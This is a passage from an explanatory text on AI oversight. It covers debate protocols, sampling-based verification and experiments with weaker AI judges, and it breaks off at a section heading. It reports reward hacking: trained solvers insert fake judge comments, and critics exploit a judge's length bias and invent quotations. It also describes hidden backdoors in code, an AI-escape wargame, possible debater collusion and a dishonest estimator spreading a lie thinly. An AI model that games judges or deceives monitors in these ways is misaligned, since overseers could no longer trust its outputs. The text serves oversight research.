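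Random checks usually miss a single error. If one of the budget's 4,096 quotations is bad, 3/ε comes to 12,288 checks, three times the number of quotations. Even an overseer who never reads the same quotation twice would have to read 3,892 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding the bad one. Random checks therefore save work only if a few errors can't overturn the conclusion. When a false conclusion has to rest on many false subclaims, a random check has a fair chance of finding one, even if nobody knows where they are.

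### An opponent that gives probabilities

In an ordinary recursive debate, the challenger has to say which subclaim is false, and an obfuscated argument makes this impossible. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in 2025, removes this task. The second AI, the estimator, only gives the probability that each subclaim is true, and the prover then has to find a mistake in those probabilities.

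1. The proposer answers the main question yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The proposer earns a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches its answer.
2. The proposer says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
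4. A trusted program draws one combination with those probabilities and works out whether it makes the claim true.
5. The proposer picks one subclaim, and the AIs return to step 2 with that subclaim as the new claim. In the last round, a person judges the claim instead.

Suppose the estimator gave a claim probability p, and the proposer called this too low. The proposer earns 1 − p if the draw makes the claim true and loses p if it makes the claim false. If the proposer called p too high, the payoffs are reversed. The estimator loses whatever the proposer earns. On average, the proposer can profit from these bets only if the estimator's probabilities conflict with each other or with the human judgement at the end.

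The vaccine plan, for example, fails in one combination of late and on-time deliveries, which neither AI can find. The proposer claims that the plan never fails. The estimator has learned that schedules this tight always fail somewhere, so it gives the claim a probability of zero. The proposer then splits the claim in two, according to whether the first delivery is late. The estimator replies that exactly one half contains the failure and that the two halves are equally likely to contain it. So whichever half the proposer picks, the estimator has given it a 1/2 probability of being free of failures. That probability rises to 3/4 for each part at the next split, then to 7/8, and so on.

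After 40 divisions, the person almost certainly judges a harmless combination, just as in an ordinary debate. But the estimator gave that combination a one in 1.1 trillion chance of failure, so the proposer earns less than a trillionth of a point. If the person instead judges the bad combination, the proposer loses almost a whole point, so on average it gains nothing by lying. Admitting at the start that the plan fails would have earned it a small but certain reward.

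### Spreading a lie thinly

A dishonest estimator can use the same method against a true claim. Suppose the proposer truthfully claims that all 100 steps of a plan are sound. The estimator says the plan fails because exactly one step is unsound, and each step is equally likely to be that one. These probabilities are consistent, and for any step the proposer picks, the estimate is off by only one percentage point.

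Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore measure how stable each division is. A division is ρ-stable if, whenever each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related. For the plan with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100. Now suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the majority decides. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If an estimator gives the conclusion zero probability, its estimate for at least one study must be off by at least 25 percentage points.

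The stakes grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so that making a lie smaller each time does not reduce the penalty for it. Suppose ρ is 4 and the AIs divide the claim three times. The estimator saves 1/256 of a point at the start by denying a true claim. It can keep its probabilities consistent if it is wrong by 1/4 after the first division, 1/16 after the second and 1/64 after the third. The human judgement has a weight of one, so the estimator loses 1/64 of a point for the last error, four times what it saved. It loses the same amount if it returns to the truth in an earlier round.

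The 2025 version defined stability using conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained an error, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected. The revised paper of July 2026 instead uses the overall probability that each answer is wrong.

Stability matters for completeness but not for soundness. If every argument the proposer can find for a true claim is unstable, the proposer may be unable to win with that claim, but instability doesn't help a dishonest proposer.

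### A guarantee on average

If the proposer can answer every subclaim and the divisions are ρ-stable, an honest proposer earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where d is the number of divisions. This minimum is 1/256 in the example. If the estimator is good enough, a proposer that answers only 80 per cent of questions correctly earns at most 80 per cent of the minimum plus a small error term. The overseer can therefore use the proposer's average earnings to tell whether training has worked.

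To prove that a good enough estimator exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine one that starts by treating all combinations of answers as equally likely. They then look for a test, built from the proposer's own behaviour, that can distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the true answers on average. If they find one, they adjust the probabilities and look again. They can bound the number of adjustments, so the final estimator needs only limited computation beyond the proposer's. Nobody could follow this procedure in practice, because each adjustment requires the true answers, so training still has to find a suitable estimator.

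The limit on the estimator's computation also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each division. This factor is 512 for three subclaims, about a billion for ten, and about 2.5 × 10^89 for 99. The guarantee is therefore practical only if each division has few subclaims.

The estimator in the proof is tailored to a particular proposer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses its best response. They suggest imitating this in training by updating the estimator several times for each proposer update. In any such equilibrium, the proposer answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. To guarantee 95 per cent accuracy in the example with three divisions, ε must be 0.01. The proposer must then be able to answer every subclaim for all but one in 25,600 questions, and no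 more than one in 25,600 questions can have unstable divisions.

An overseer with one plan to approve can't rely on an average. If one question in 100,000 concerns an irreversible decision and the proposer lies only about that one, its average reward falls by about 0.001 per cent, which is too little to notice.

### How many errors a conclusion can absorb

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a protocol that works for each question separately. It covers the same class of arguments, because the stability number ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity already known in complexity theory.

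Suppose everyone has agreed on a rule that turns answers to the subclaims into an answer to the main claim. Given the proposer's answers, call a set B of them sensitive if reversing every answer in B would change the conclusion. Give each sensitive set a weight w_B of zero or more. Then ρ is the largest possible total weight when no single answer belongs to sets that together weigh more than 1:

ρ = max Σ w_B, where for every answer i the weights w_B of the sets containing i add up to at most 1

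This is a linear program, a problem of maximising or minimising a sum under constraints that are also sums. Every linear program has a mirror image, called its dual, with the same solution. Here the dual puts a weight t_i of zero or more on each answer:

ρ = min Σ t_i, where for every sensitive set B the weights t_i of the answers in B add up to at least 1

The first form measures how many ways there are to overturn the conclusion without using the same answers too often. The second gives the challenger a way to choose which answer to examine.

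Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and the proposer says that 66 do. The claim is false only if the true number is 49 or fewer, which requires at least 17 of those 66 answers to be wrong. A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 papers satisfies the second form and gives a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. Spreading weight evenly over all sets of 17 supporting papers gives the same total in the first form, so neither total can be improved.

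| What the proposer says | Fewest errors that overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 99 of 99 papers support the claim | 50 | 2.0 |
| 80 of 99 | 31 | 2.6 |
| 66 of 99 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 55 of 99 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 50 |
| 99 of 99, and the rule requires all of them | 1 | 99 |

A proposer gains nothing by exaggerating. If only 49 papers support the claim and the proposer says that all 99 do, 50 of its answers are false, so checking one answer at random exposes a false one more than half the time.

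### Object or sample

The proposer (Alice in the paper) begins by answering the main question. At each level, the debate has three steps.

1. The proposer divides the current claim into subclaims and answers each of them. If these answers don't imply its answer to the current claim, it loses.
2. The challenger (Bob) calculates ρ for these answers. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the proposer loses because its argument is too sensitive.
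3. Otherwise, the challenger picks a subclaim at random, choosing subclaim i with probability t_i divided by the total of all the weights. That subclaim becomes the current claim.

After d levels, a person judges the last subclaim, and the proposer wins if the person agrees with its answer.

An honest proposer with a suitable argument always wins. Now suppose that the proposer's answer to the current claim is false. Its answers to the subclaims imply that false answer, while the true answers would imply the opposite. The answers it got wrong therefore form a sensitive set. Their weights add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most ρ, so

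probability of picking a false answer ≥ 1/ρ

The same is true at the next level, where the proposer must defend the false answer the challenger picked. After d levels, the person sees a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d, unless the proposer has already lost.

Suppose each claim depends on a majority of 99 subclaims, there are three levels, and the limit on ρ is 4. The complete argument has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the lowest level. One debate catches a liar with probability at least 1/64, so 191 debates catch it at least once with probability 95 per cent. Since an honest proposer never loses, a single loss is enough to reject its claim. If each judgement takes an hour, people need 191 hours instead of nearly a million. If the proposer could use bare majorities of 50 out of 99, they would need about 374,000 hours.

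The calculation assumes that judges make no mistakes. If they are wrong 1 per cent of the time, an honest proposer wins all 191 debates only about 15 per cent of the time. Having three independent judges decide each debate by majority vote raises this to about 94 per cent and requires 573 judgements in total.

The challenger doesn't have to know which answers are false, and it follows the same procedure against every proposer. Honest play is therefore a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the opponent does. The challenger does have to calculate the weights, which takes one division for a majority rule. But 99 answers have about 6.3 × 10^29 possible subsets, so there may be no practical way to find the weights for a complicated rule.

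The protocol also rejects some true claims. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, an honest proposer fails the sensitivity test unless it finds another argument. The protocol does not test whether a majority of papers is good evidence, so everyone must accept beforehand that correct answers to the subclaims lead to the correct conclusion.

### Why the search cannot be much shorter

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that ρ^d is close to the best possible. Consider any procedure that looks up m answers at the bottom of a fixed argument. If ρ is at least as large at every division as assumed, and the procedure is wrong with probability at most δ, then

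m ≥ (1 − 2δ)ρ^d

For ρ = 4, three levels and an error rate of 5 per cent, this gives at least 58 look-ups.

The proof for one level uses the first form of the linear program and picks a sensitive set at random, in proportion to the weights w_B. Each answer is in the chosen set with probability at most 1/ρ. A procedure that looks up m answers therefore looks inside the chosen set at most m/ρ times on average, so there is a sensitive set that it enters with probability at most m/ρ. Reversing the answers in that set changes the correct conclusion, but the answers the procedure looks up usually stay the same. With several levels, the proof picks a set of subclaims, then a set below each of those, and each level reduces the chance of hitting the resulting set by a factor of ρ.

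The count m includes answers that the challenger looks up, so the theorem limits the combined work of the challenger and the judge. It does not require 58 human judgements, and doubly-efficient debate needs only one, because the AIs write out and inspect all 970,299 answers using their own predictions of what people would say. For an argument of this size, that may be the better choice. With ten levels, there would be about 9 × 10^19 answers, too many to write out. Sampling would take about three million debates for 95 per cent confidence, which is more than most overseers could judge in person.

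The lower bound also assumes that human judgement is a black box and that every question at the bottom is different. If all the questions were the same, one look-up would answer them all. Real judgements fall in between, because someone who accepts one quotation will probably accept a similar one from the same supplier. A protocol that used such regularities could in principle do better than the bound. Shamir's theorem on checking PSPACE claims with a single prover shows how much can be gained when the computation is not a black box, but applying it here would require something like the source code of a person's judgement.

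### One AI and no opponent

Both protocols need a second AI that tries to win. Chen and colleagues showed in July 2026 that an overseer needs only one AI if the conclusion is robust. They call a computation ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the human answers change. If a changed answer leads to different later questions, the procedure continues with those questions and their correct answers, and only the deliberate changes count towards ε.

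In the caffeine and learning example, the AI carries out the whole review of studies, predicting what a person would say at each point, and lists every question with its answer. It then has to convince a verifier that the result is correct.

1. The AI sends a short fingerprint of the list, made with a cryptographic hash. It can later reveal any entry and prove that the entry was on the list, but it can no longer change one.
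2. The AI proves that it knows a list with this fingerprint, and that the instructions lead from the answers on it to the stated result. It does this with a method that Joe Kilian published in 1992, whose messages stay short even when the list is very long.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The AI reveals them, and people answer the same questions. If any answer differs, the verifier rejects the result.

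If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, all 2/ε checks succeed with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), or about 13.5 per cent. Otherwise, robustness guarantees that the result is still correct. With ε = 0.01, checking 200 judgements limits the chance of missing the problem to about 13.5 per cent, and checking 300 reduces it to 5 per cent. These numbers are the same whether the review contains 20,000 judgements or 20 million. Without the fingerprint, the AI could wait to see which judgements the verifier chose and answer only those honestly.

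This proof is sound only against an AI that cannot break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give proofs that hold against an AI with unlimited computing power. The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the length of each question. In it, ℓ is the number of human judgements in the full computation, D is the length of the computation's longest chain of steps, n is the length of the input, and a is the number of layers in which questions depend on earlier answers. The first two proofs fail to catch a false result with probability at most 2^(−σ).

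| Computation | Sound against | Human judgements | Rounds | Verifier's running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, all questions known in advance | Any AI | σ/ε | D | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust, questions depend on earlier answers | Any AI | σa/ε | aD | σa(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust, with cryptography | AIs that cannot break it | 1/ε | Constant | 1/ε + n |
| Low-degree oracle, with cryptography | AIs that cannot break it | 1 | log n | n |

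The proofs in the first two rows use a method that reads only a few entries of a long list to detect when it is far from every acceptable one. But the AI holds the list and could invent entries when the verifier asks for them. If all the questions are known in advance, the AI can prove that the revealed questions are the right ones, and people then check the answers. If later questions depend on earlier answers, a dishonest AI could choose between many slightly altered lists after seeing where the verifier looks. To prevent this, the AI must first send a checksum for each layer, chosen so that at most one list close to the correct one can match it.

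In practice, an honest AI won't predict people perfectly. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, it has only about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 checks with no mismatches. An overseer can allow for some errors if the conclusion is robust. Suppose the conclusion would still hold if 5 per cent of the answers were wrong, and the overseer accepts up to eight mismatches in 300 checks. An AI that gets 1 per cent of answers wrong then passes more than 99 per cent of the time, while one that gets 5 per cent wrong passes less than 4 per cent of the time.

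### Robustness compared with ρ

If a computation is ε-robust, its ρ is at most about 1/ε. Each of the ℓ answers can have a weight of 1/(εℓ), so any set large enough to overturn the result weighs at least 1. But ρ may be far smaller, because the weights can be unequal.

Suppose a plan is sound if most of 99 papers support the treatment and the dose in the plan is correct. The proposer says that 66 papers support the treatment and that the dose is right. A false answer about the dose, just one of the 100 answers, could overturn the conclusion, so 3/ε checks would be more than the number of answers. The dual puts a weight of 1 on the dose and 1/17 on each supporting paper, which makes ρ about 4.9. A challenger using these weights examines the dose about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent if all 100 answers had equal weight.

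For the three-level argument with 970,299 claims, a liar needs at least 17³ = 4,913 false answers at the bottom if it reports 66 supporting subclaims out of 99 at every division. That is about 0.5 per cent of the total, so a single AI can prove the conclusion with about 600 random judgements. This is three times as many as the debate needs, but the AI needs no opponent. However, it has to produce all 970,299 answers, whereas the proposer in each debate gives at most 297 below the main claim. The single AI also has to follow a procedure that the verifier can describe in advance. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check work that nobody knows how to describe.

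### When one question is enough

The last row of the table doesn't require robustness. It covers oracles whose answers follow a polynomial of low degree.

Suppose the oracle answers every number with its square, and an AI has asked about 3, 5 and 7. The formula 2i + 1 gives the questions for i = 1, 2 and 3, so (2i + 1)² should give the answers 9, 25 and 49. If the AI changes 25 to 26, it has to use a different quadratic formula for the answers, and the two formulas agree only at i = 1 and i = 3. The verifier picks i = 10, where the formula for the questions gives 21, and asks the oracle about 21, a number the AI never needed. The oracle answers 441 but the altered formula gives 378, so this single query reveals that the AI changed an answer.

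In the real protocol, the AI commits to both formulas before the verifier picks a point from a finite set of numbers. If there are a million questions, the oracle has degree 100 and the set contains 2^128 numbers, the probability that a false formula agrees with the true one at that point is less than one in 10^30.

People can't serve as this oracle, because the random point almost never corresponds to a meaningful question and nobody knows a polynomial that describes human judgement. A database is more suitable, since there is a standard way to extend its entries to a polynomial. The method could therefore help an overseer confirm that an AI used a large database correctly, as long as someone trustworthy can evaluate the polynomial.

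### Plans with slack

A plan with 50 steps that must all succeed has ρ = 50, so sampling steps is no cheaper than checking all of them. Whether a plan is robust depends mostly on how much failure the overall goal allows. If at least k out of many parts must succeed and the AI claims that s of them will, then

ρ = s/(s − k + 1)

Suppose an AI claims, for each of 95 clinics out of 100, that its plan will get vaccine there on time. If the plan needs to reach only 80 clinics, at least 16 of those claims must be false for it to fail, and ρ is 95/16, or about 5.9. If it needs to reach all 95, one false claim is enough for it to fail, and ρ is 95.

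Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This corrects random mistakes but helps much less against an AI that chooses where to put its errors. Suppose that 100 quotations must all be reasonable. If three people judge each one, there are 300 answers, but two false answers about the same quotation are enough to overturn the conclusion. The share of answers that must be false to overturn it therefore falls from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, and ρ rises from 100 to 150. Giving every clinic three suppliers when it needs two has the same effect if every clinic must be supplied. The backups make the plan more likely to work but no easier to check by sampling.

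A budget can have slack too. Suppose the 4,096 lines come to 500,000 dollars less than the limit, and the overseer knows that no line is too low by more than 5,000 dollars. At least 100 lines must then be wrong to bring the true total to the limit, so ρ is at most about 41, and 122 random quotations are enough for 95 per cent confidence. If some lines could be too low by more than others, the overseer should pick each line with a probability proportional to its largest possible error. The argument needs some cap on the errors, because otherwise a single understatement could use up all the slack.

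An overseer may also be able to replace a claim with one that is easier to test. The claim that the vaccine plan never fails is extremely sensitive, but the claim that it fails in less than 1 per cent of the 1.1 trillion combinations is easy to test. A program can simulate 300 random combinations in a third of a second and would almost certainly find no failure. That result is reassuring if every combination is equally likely, but not if somebody could choose which deliveries to delay.

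Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that most problems fall into two groups: mathematical proofs, which depend on every step, and scientific conclusions, which usually rest on many pieces of noisy evidence. They suggest requiring machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest. For a delivery plan, a validator could check that every action is possible, while people check a sample of the judgements about road conditions or suppliers. Chen and colleagues leave the question of which realistic tasks are robust to future work.

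Evidence can also look more robust than it is. Suppose 20 of the 66 papers in favour of a treatment use the same faulty data. If a reader can recognise the fault in any one of them, sampling works as well as before, because there are 20 chances to find it. But the fault may be visible only when someone compares several papers. In that case the judge accepts every paper it sees, and ρ is still 3.9.

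## Tests with judges weaker than the AI they check

The theorems about debate mostly assume a judge who never makes a mistake. To test debate with a fallible judge, researchers ask a weaker language model to judge a stronger one on problems whose answers they know but don't show the judge. They then count how often the judge's verdicts are right.

These experiments can address three questions: whether debate helps the judge decide, whether it improves a model trained on the judge's verdicts, and whether it reduces how much the judge has to read. The answers may differ. For example, a critic might help the judge at first but learn to fool it during training, and a judge might decide better only because it reads more.

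### Does a critic improve the verdict?

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied the first question in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, using 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, writes a solution. Another copy, the critic, reads it and says whether it agrees. Both argue for their positions over two rounds, and the weaker model decides whether the solution is correct.

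They compared this with two simpler arrangements. In consultancy, the proposer argues for its solution and nobody replies. In the answer-only condition, the judge sees only the problem and the solution.

The gap in ability between the AI and its judge varied widely. Working alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 per cent of the logic puzzles, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 60.5 per cent, and its judge, Opus 4.5, solved 28.8 per cent. On the programming problems, the gaps were only 9 to 13 percentage points.

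The same researchers added maths problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for correct solutions and a score for wrong ones. Each score is 2c/(2c + m), where c is the number of solutions of that kind the judge labels correctly and m is the total number of mistakes it makes. If 60.8 per cent of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 60.8 per cent but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because its score for wrong solutions is zero.

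| Task | Debater, then judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate | Accuracy gain of debate over consultancy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 10.8 (5.0 to 17.5) |
| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 10.9 (4.2 to 17.6) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 7.6 (5.2 to 9.7) |
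| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.3 (−0.4 to 3.1) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.6 (−2.2 to 3.4) |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | 2.5 (1.0 to 4.1) |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 5.0 (1.8 to 8.1) |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | 1.5 (−0.5 to 3.4) |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows. In the three logic and code rows with gains, the judge approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often with debate and rejected correct ones about as often. Approving fewer wrong solutions matters in training because a model rewarded for a wrong answer learns to repeat the mistake.

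Debate compares less favourably with showing the judge only the answer. On maths, consultancy, where the judge hears the proposer defend its solution, made every judge worse, so debate could beat consultancy without helping the judge. Debate scored about the same as answer-only judging with gpt-oss and lower with the smallest judge. Debate's lead over consultancy for the large Qwen pair on code also depends on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, consultancy improved and the lead fell from 14 points of macro-F1 to 7.

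A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 favours balanced judges, so debate could score higher just by making the judge approve less often. Elasky and colleagues calculated that this effect would account for about one point of the large Qwen pair's 14-point gain on code. They also published the accuracy figures in the last column, which show smaller gains but support the same conclusion.

### When the judge copies the critic

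In the original five logic and code pairs, debate helped only if the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could on its own. In every pair, the stronger model was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone wasn't enough for debate to help. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

The judges also differed in how they responded to the critic. Where debate helped, the judges nearly always did some checking of their own. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82 per cent of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 31 per cent with a critic. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

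Even the judges that did more checking may have relied heavily on the critic. On code, the large Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop may be because the questions the critic gets wrong are likely to be harder for the judge too. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge often accepted the critic's view without checking it.

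If so, the gains depend on a critic that favors the correct answer. The critic here could agree with the proposer and had not been trained to win. The same commenter said the setup sounded more like "a scaffolded grader" than adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that their format wasn't adversarial.

The later rounds also made little difference. In the pairs that benefited, the judge's verdict was the same with and without the rebuttals 94 to 99 per cent of the time. In the theory of debate, a long exchange helps by narrowing a large dispute to a small one, but these judges could already see the whole problem and needed only one good criticism.

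### What earlier experiments tested

Older experiments often hid the evidence from the judge. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a design in which only the debaters, not the judge, have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The debaters can show the judge certified quotations from it. In the consultancy version, a single AI has a 50 per cent chance of being assigned the wrong answer to argue for, so a judge who always believed it would be right half the time. The talk presents consultancy as a stand-in for training on human feedback.

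According to Elasky and colleagues, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found gains from debate in this hidden-story setting. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to maths, code, logic and images. When the judge could see everything, debate had little or no advantage over consultancy, so much of the earlier gain may have come from debaters showing the judge passages it couldn't otherwise read.

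The 2026 experiments show that debate can also help a judge who sees the whole problem, at least with some pairs of models. They use a fairer form of consultancy, in which the AI defends its own answer instead of an assigned one. Researchers now also train models on the judges' verdicts and measure whether the models' own answers improve.

### How success changes with skill

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* examines what happens as the capability gap between overseer and AI grows. Each of its four games has a Guard, who tries to catch or stop an opponent called Houdini. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden killer. In debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests, and the Guard inspects the program. In Wargames, one AI tries to escape from a fictional company, another tries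 to stop it, and a third decides what happens.

Every model receives one Elo score as Guard and another as Houdini. If these scores are E_G and E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A Guard rated 100 points above its opponent wins 64 per cent of the time. The study then relates each game score to the model's general score g, taken from Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers. Below some level g₁, the model can't play properly and its game score stays flat. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, the game score rises by α points for every point of g. Above g₂ it is flat again, because more general ability no longer helps.

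The researchers first tested this relation on a game in which two players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who always brings the count to 1, 6, 11 or 16 is certain to win. The models wrote programs to play the game. The weakest models did equally badly, scores rose with ability among the mid-range models, and the strongest models' scores levelled off once they found this strategy.

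In debates on three of four sets of questions, judges with more general ability scored higher, while debaters with more general ability scored about the same. A stronger debater faces an equally strong opponent, so its extra skill doesn't favour the wrong side. In Backdoor Code, the attacker's score rose much faster with general ability than the inspector's, though stronger attackers mostly got better at writing backdoors that worked, rather than at hiding them. These differences help explain why oversight across a 400-point gap in general ability succeeded about half the time in debate but far less often in the other games.

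The debate result assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but according to the study, advanced AIs might cooperate to deceive the judge. The models in the study also had not been trained on the judge's verdicts. Such training can teach a debater the weaknesses of a particular judge.

### Training a model on the verdicts

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model produces answers, an AI judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model may then learn to get high scores without getting better at the task, which is a form of reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found this even with judges that reason before they decide. Models trained against these judges produced adversarial outputs that scored well with a separate gold-standard judge and on a widely used benchmark.

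In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic prevents this. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition maths, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the problems on its own. The model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

The judge votes eight times on each solution. If six votes are in favour, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The same model learns both roles. The table gives the highest accuracy each method reached on problems outside the training set.

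| What the training rewards | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's verdict, without a critic | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| The judge's verdict after hearing a critic | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| A match with the known answer | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Adding a critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on verified answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9 per cent probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same question as independent. They also pooled three runs without a critic and four debate runs with different settings, and had only one run with verified answers.

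The researchers considered the results after the peak more important. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic. It did this in about 90 per cent of its answers when training was 30 per cent complete, and in nearly all of them by 60 per cent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters on tasks without known answers, where nobody can see when accuracy peaks and training should stop.

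Debate stopped improving after about 40 per cent of the training steps, when its results were still worse than those from training on verified answers. The researchers don't know why it stopped improving, but one experiment suggests that the judge is partly responsible. A critic learned to recognise wrong solutions when it was trained on true answers, but made only slow progress when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth.

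### Critics that learn to fool the judge

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues think players will probably learn to exploit the judge unless restrained. They limited criticisms to between 50 and 150 words, which kept the game balanced but left little room to explain a subtle error.

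Telling the critic to be honest had no lasting effect. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on the judge rejecting them. Late in training, it rarely admitted that a solution was correct and often complained about ambiguities in the question.

The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Critics easily swayed this judge by inventing quotations. Letting the solver answer the criticism improved the verdicts, and accuracy nearly matched that of debate with the normal judge, even though the solver's replies were full of capital letters and accusations.

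Solvers told to give wrong answers soon learned to ignore the instruction because correct solutions earned more reward. The researchers call this a mild test. It does not show what would happen with an AI that had its own reasons to deceive.

### Does the critic need training too?

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first clear gain in judges' accuracy from training debaters, after earlier attempts had failed. Its debaters argued for assigned answers to questions about a story, so the experiment measured how well the judge decided, not whether a model learned to give better answers.

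Arcadia Alignment, a research group, simulated training without changing any model. It generated 50 solutions to each question and 50 criticisms of each solution, then selected the ones that did best with a weaker judge. Including rebuttals, this took more than 52,000 model calls per question and cost about $500. The main experiments covered only 28 questions.

On programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge preferred lowered accuracy, but adding a critic raised it. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming problems and logic puzzles, but lowered it on formal proofs. On those proofs, giving the solver more space to think worked better than debate.

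Selecting the most effective criticisms didn't measurably change the accuracy of the chosen solutions. This seems to conflict with preliminary trials by Kenton and colleagues, in which a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic. But a small benefit could easily be missed with only 28 questions. Training can also produce a new trick that works on every question, which selecting from a fixed pool can't do. It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the two AIs adapting to each other.

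Prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to prevent obfuscated arguments, has had a much less successful trial. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to debate questions about long passages. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. None of the models showed clear signs of learning, and the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the original claim.

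Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can achieve, but the limits of small models could also explain their results. They also trained the estimator directly on labels for each subclaim, whereas in the theorem's protocol the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The debates were too shallow to test obfuscated arguments, so the experiment neither confirms nor refutes the theorem.

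### Does the judge read less?

In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, debate gives the judge more to read, because the judge receives the criticism in addition to the question and the whole visible solution. In the older experiments, a judge without the story reads less, but only because the researchers withhold it. Those experiments show what a judge can decide from a few quotations, but not how much more the judge would need if the story were ten times as long.

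The theory predicts that the amount a judge must read grows with the logarithm of the amount of material. To test this, researchers could plant one error in each of several budgets of different lengths, show the judge only the lines it selects, and record how many bits it reads before its verdicts become reliable. None of the studies described here reports such a test.

None of these tests has a weaker judge check an allocation or a plan. Elasky and colleagues hope debate will eventually help with tasks such as long-term planning, but they test it on code, logic and maths.

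*From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) comes closest to such a test. It uses debate between AI agents to turn written problems into optimisation models, which people often use to allocate resources. On one set of difficult problems, a single round of debate raised accuracy from 54.1 to 79.3 per cent. Further rounds added little and sometimes lowered accuracy. These figures measure how well the system solves the problems, not whether a weaker judge could check its answers.

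Delivery plans would suit both of the missing tests because a program can generate them at any length and a validator can give the correct verdict on each one.

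## How people review plans, and how true arguments can mislead them

People who review the work of AI agents miss many errors, even with the evidence in front of them, yet most theorems about debate and sampling treat a person's answers as correct by definition. Even a judge who never makes a mistake may be misled, because a debater can win with true statements and choose them to influence the judge's next decision.

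### Three studies of people checking an agent

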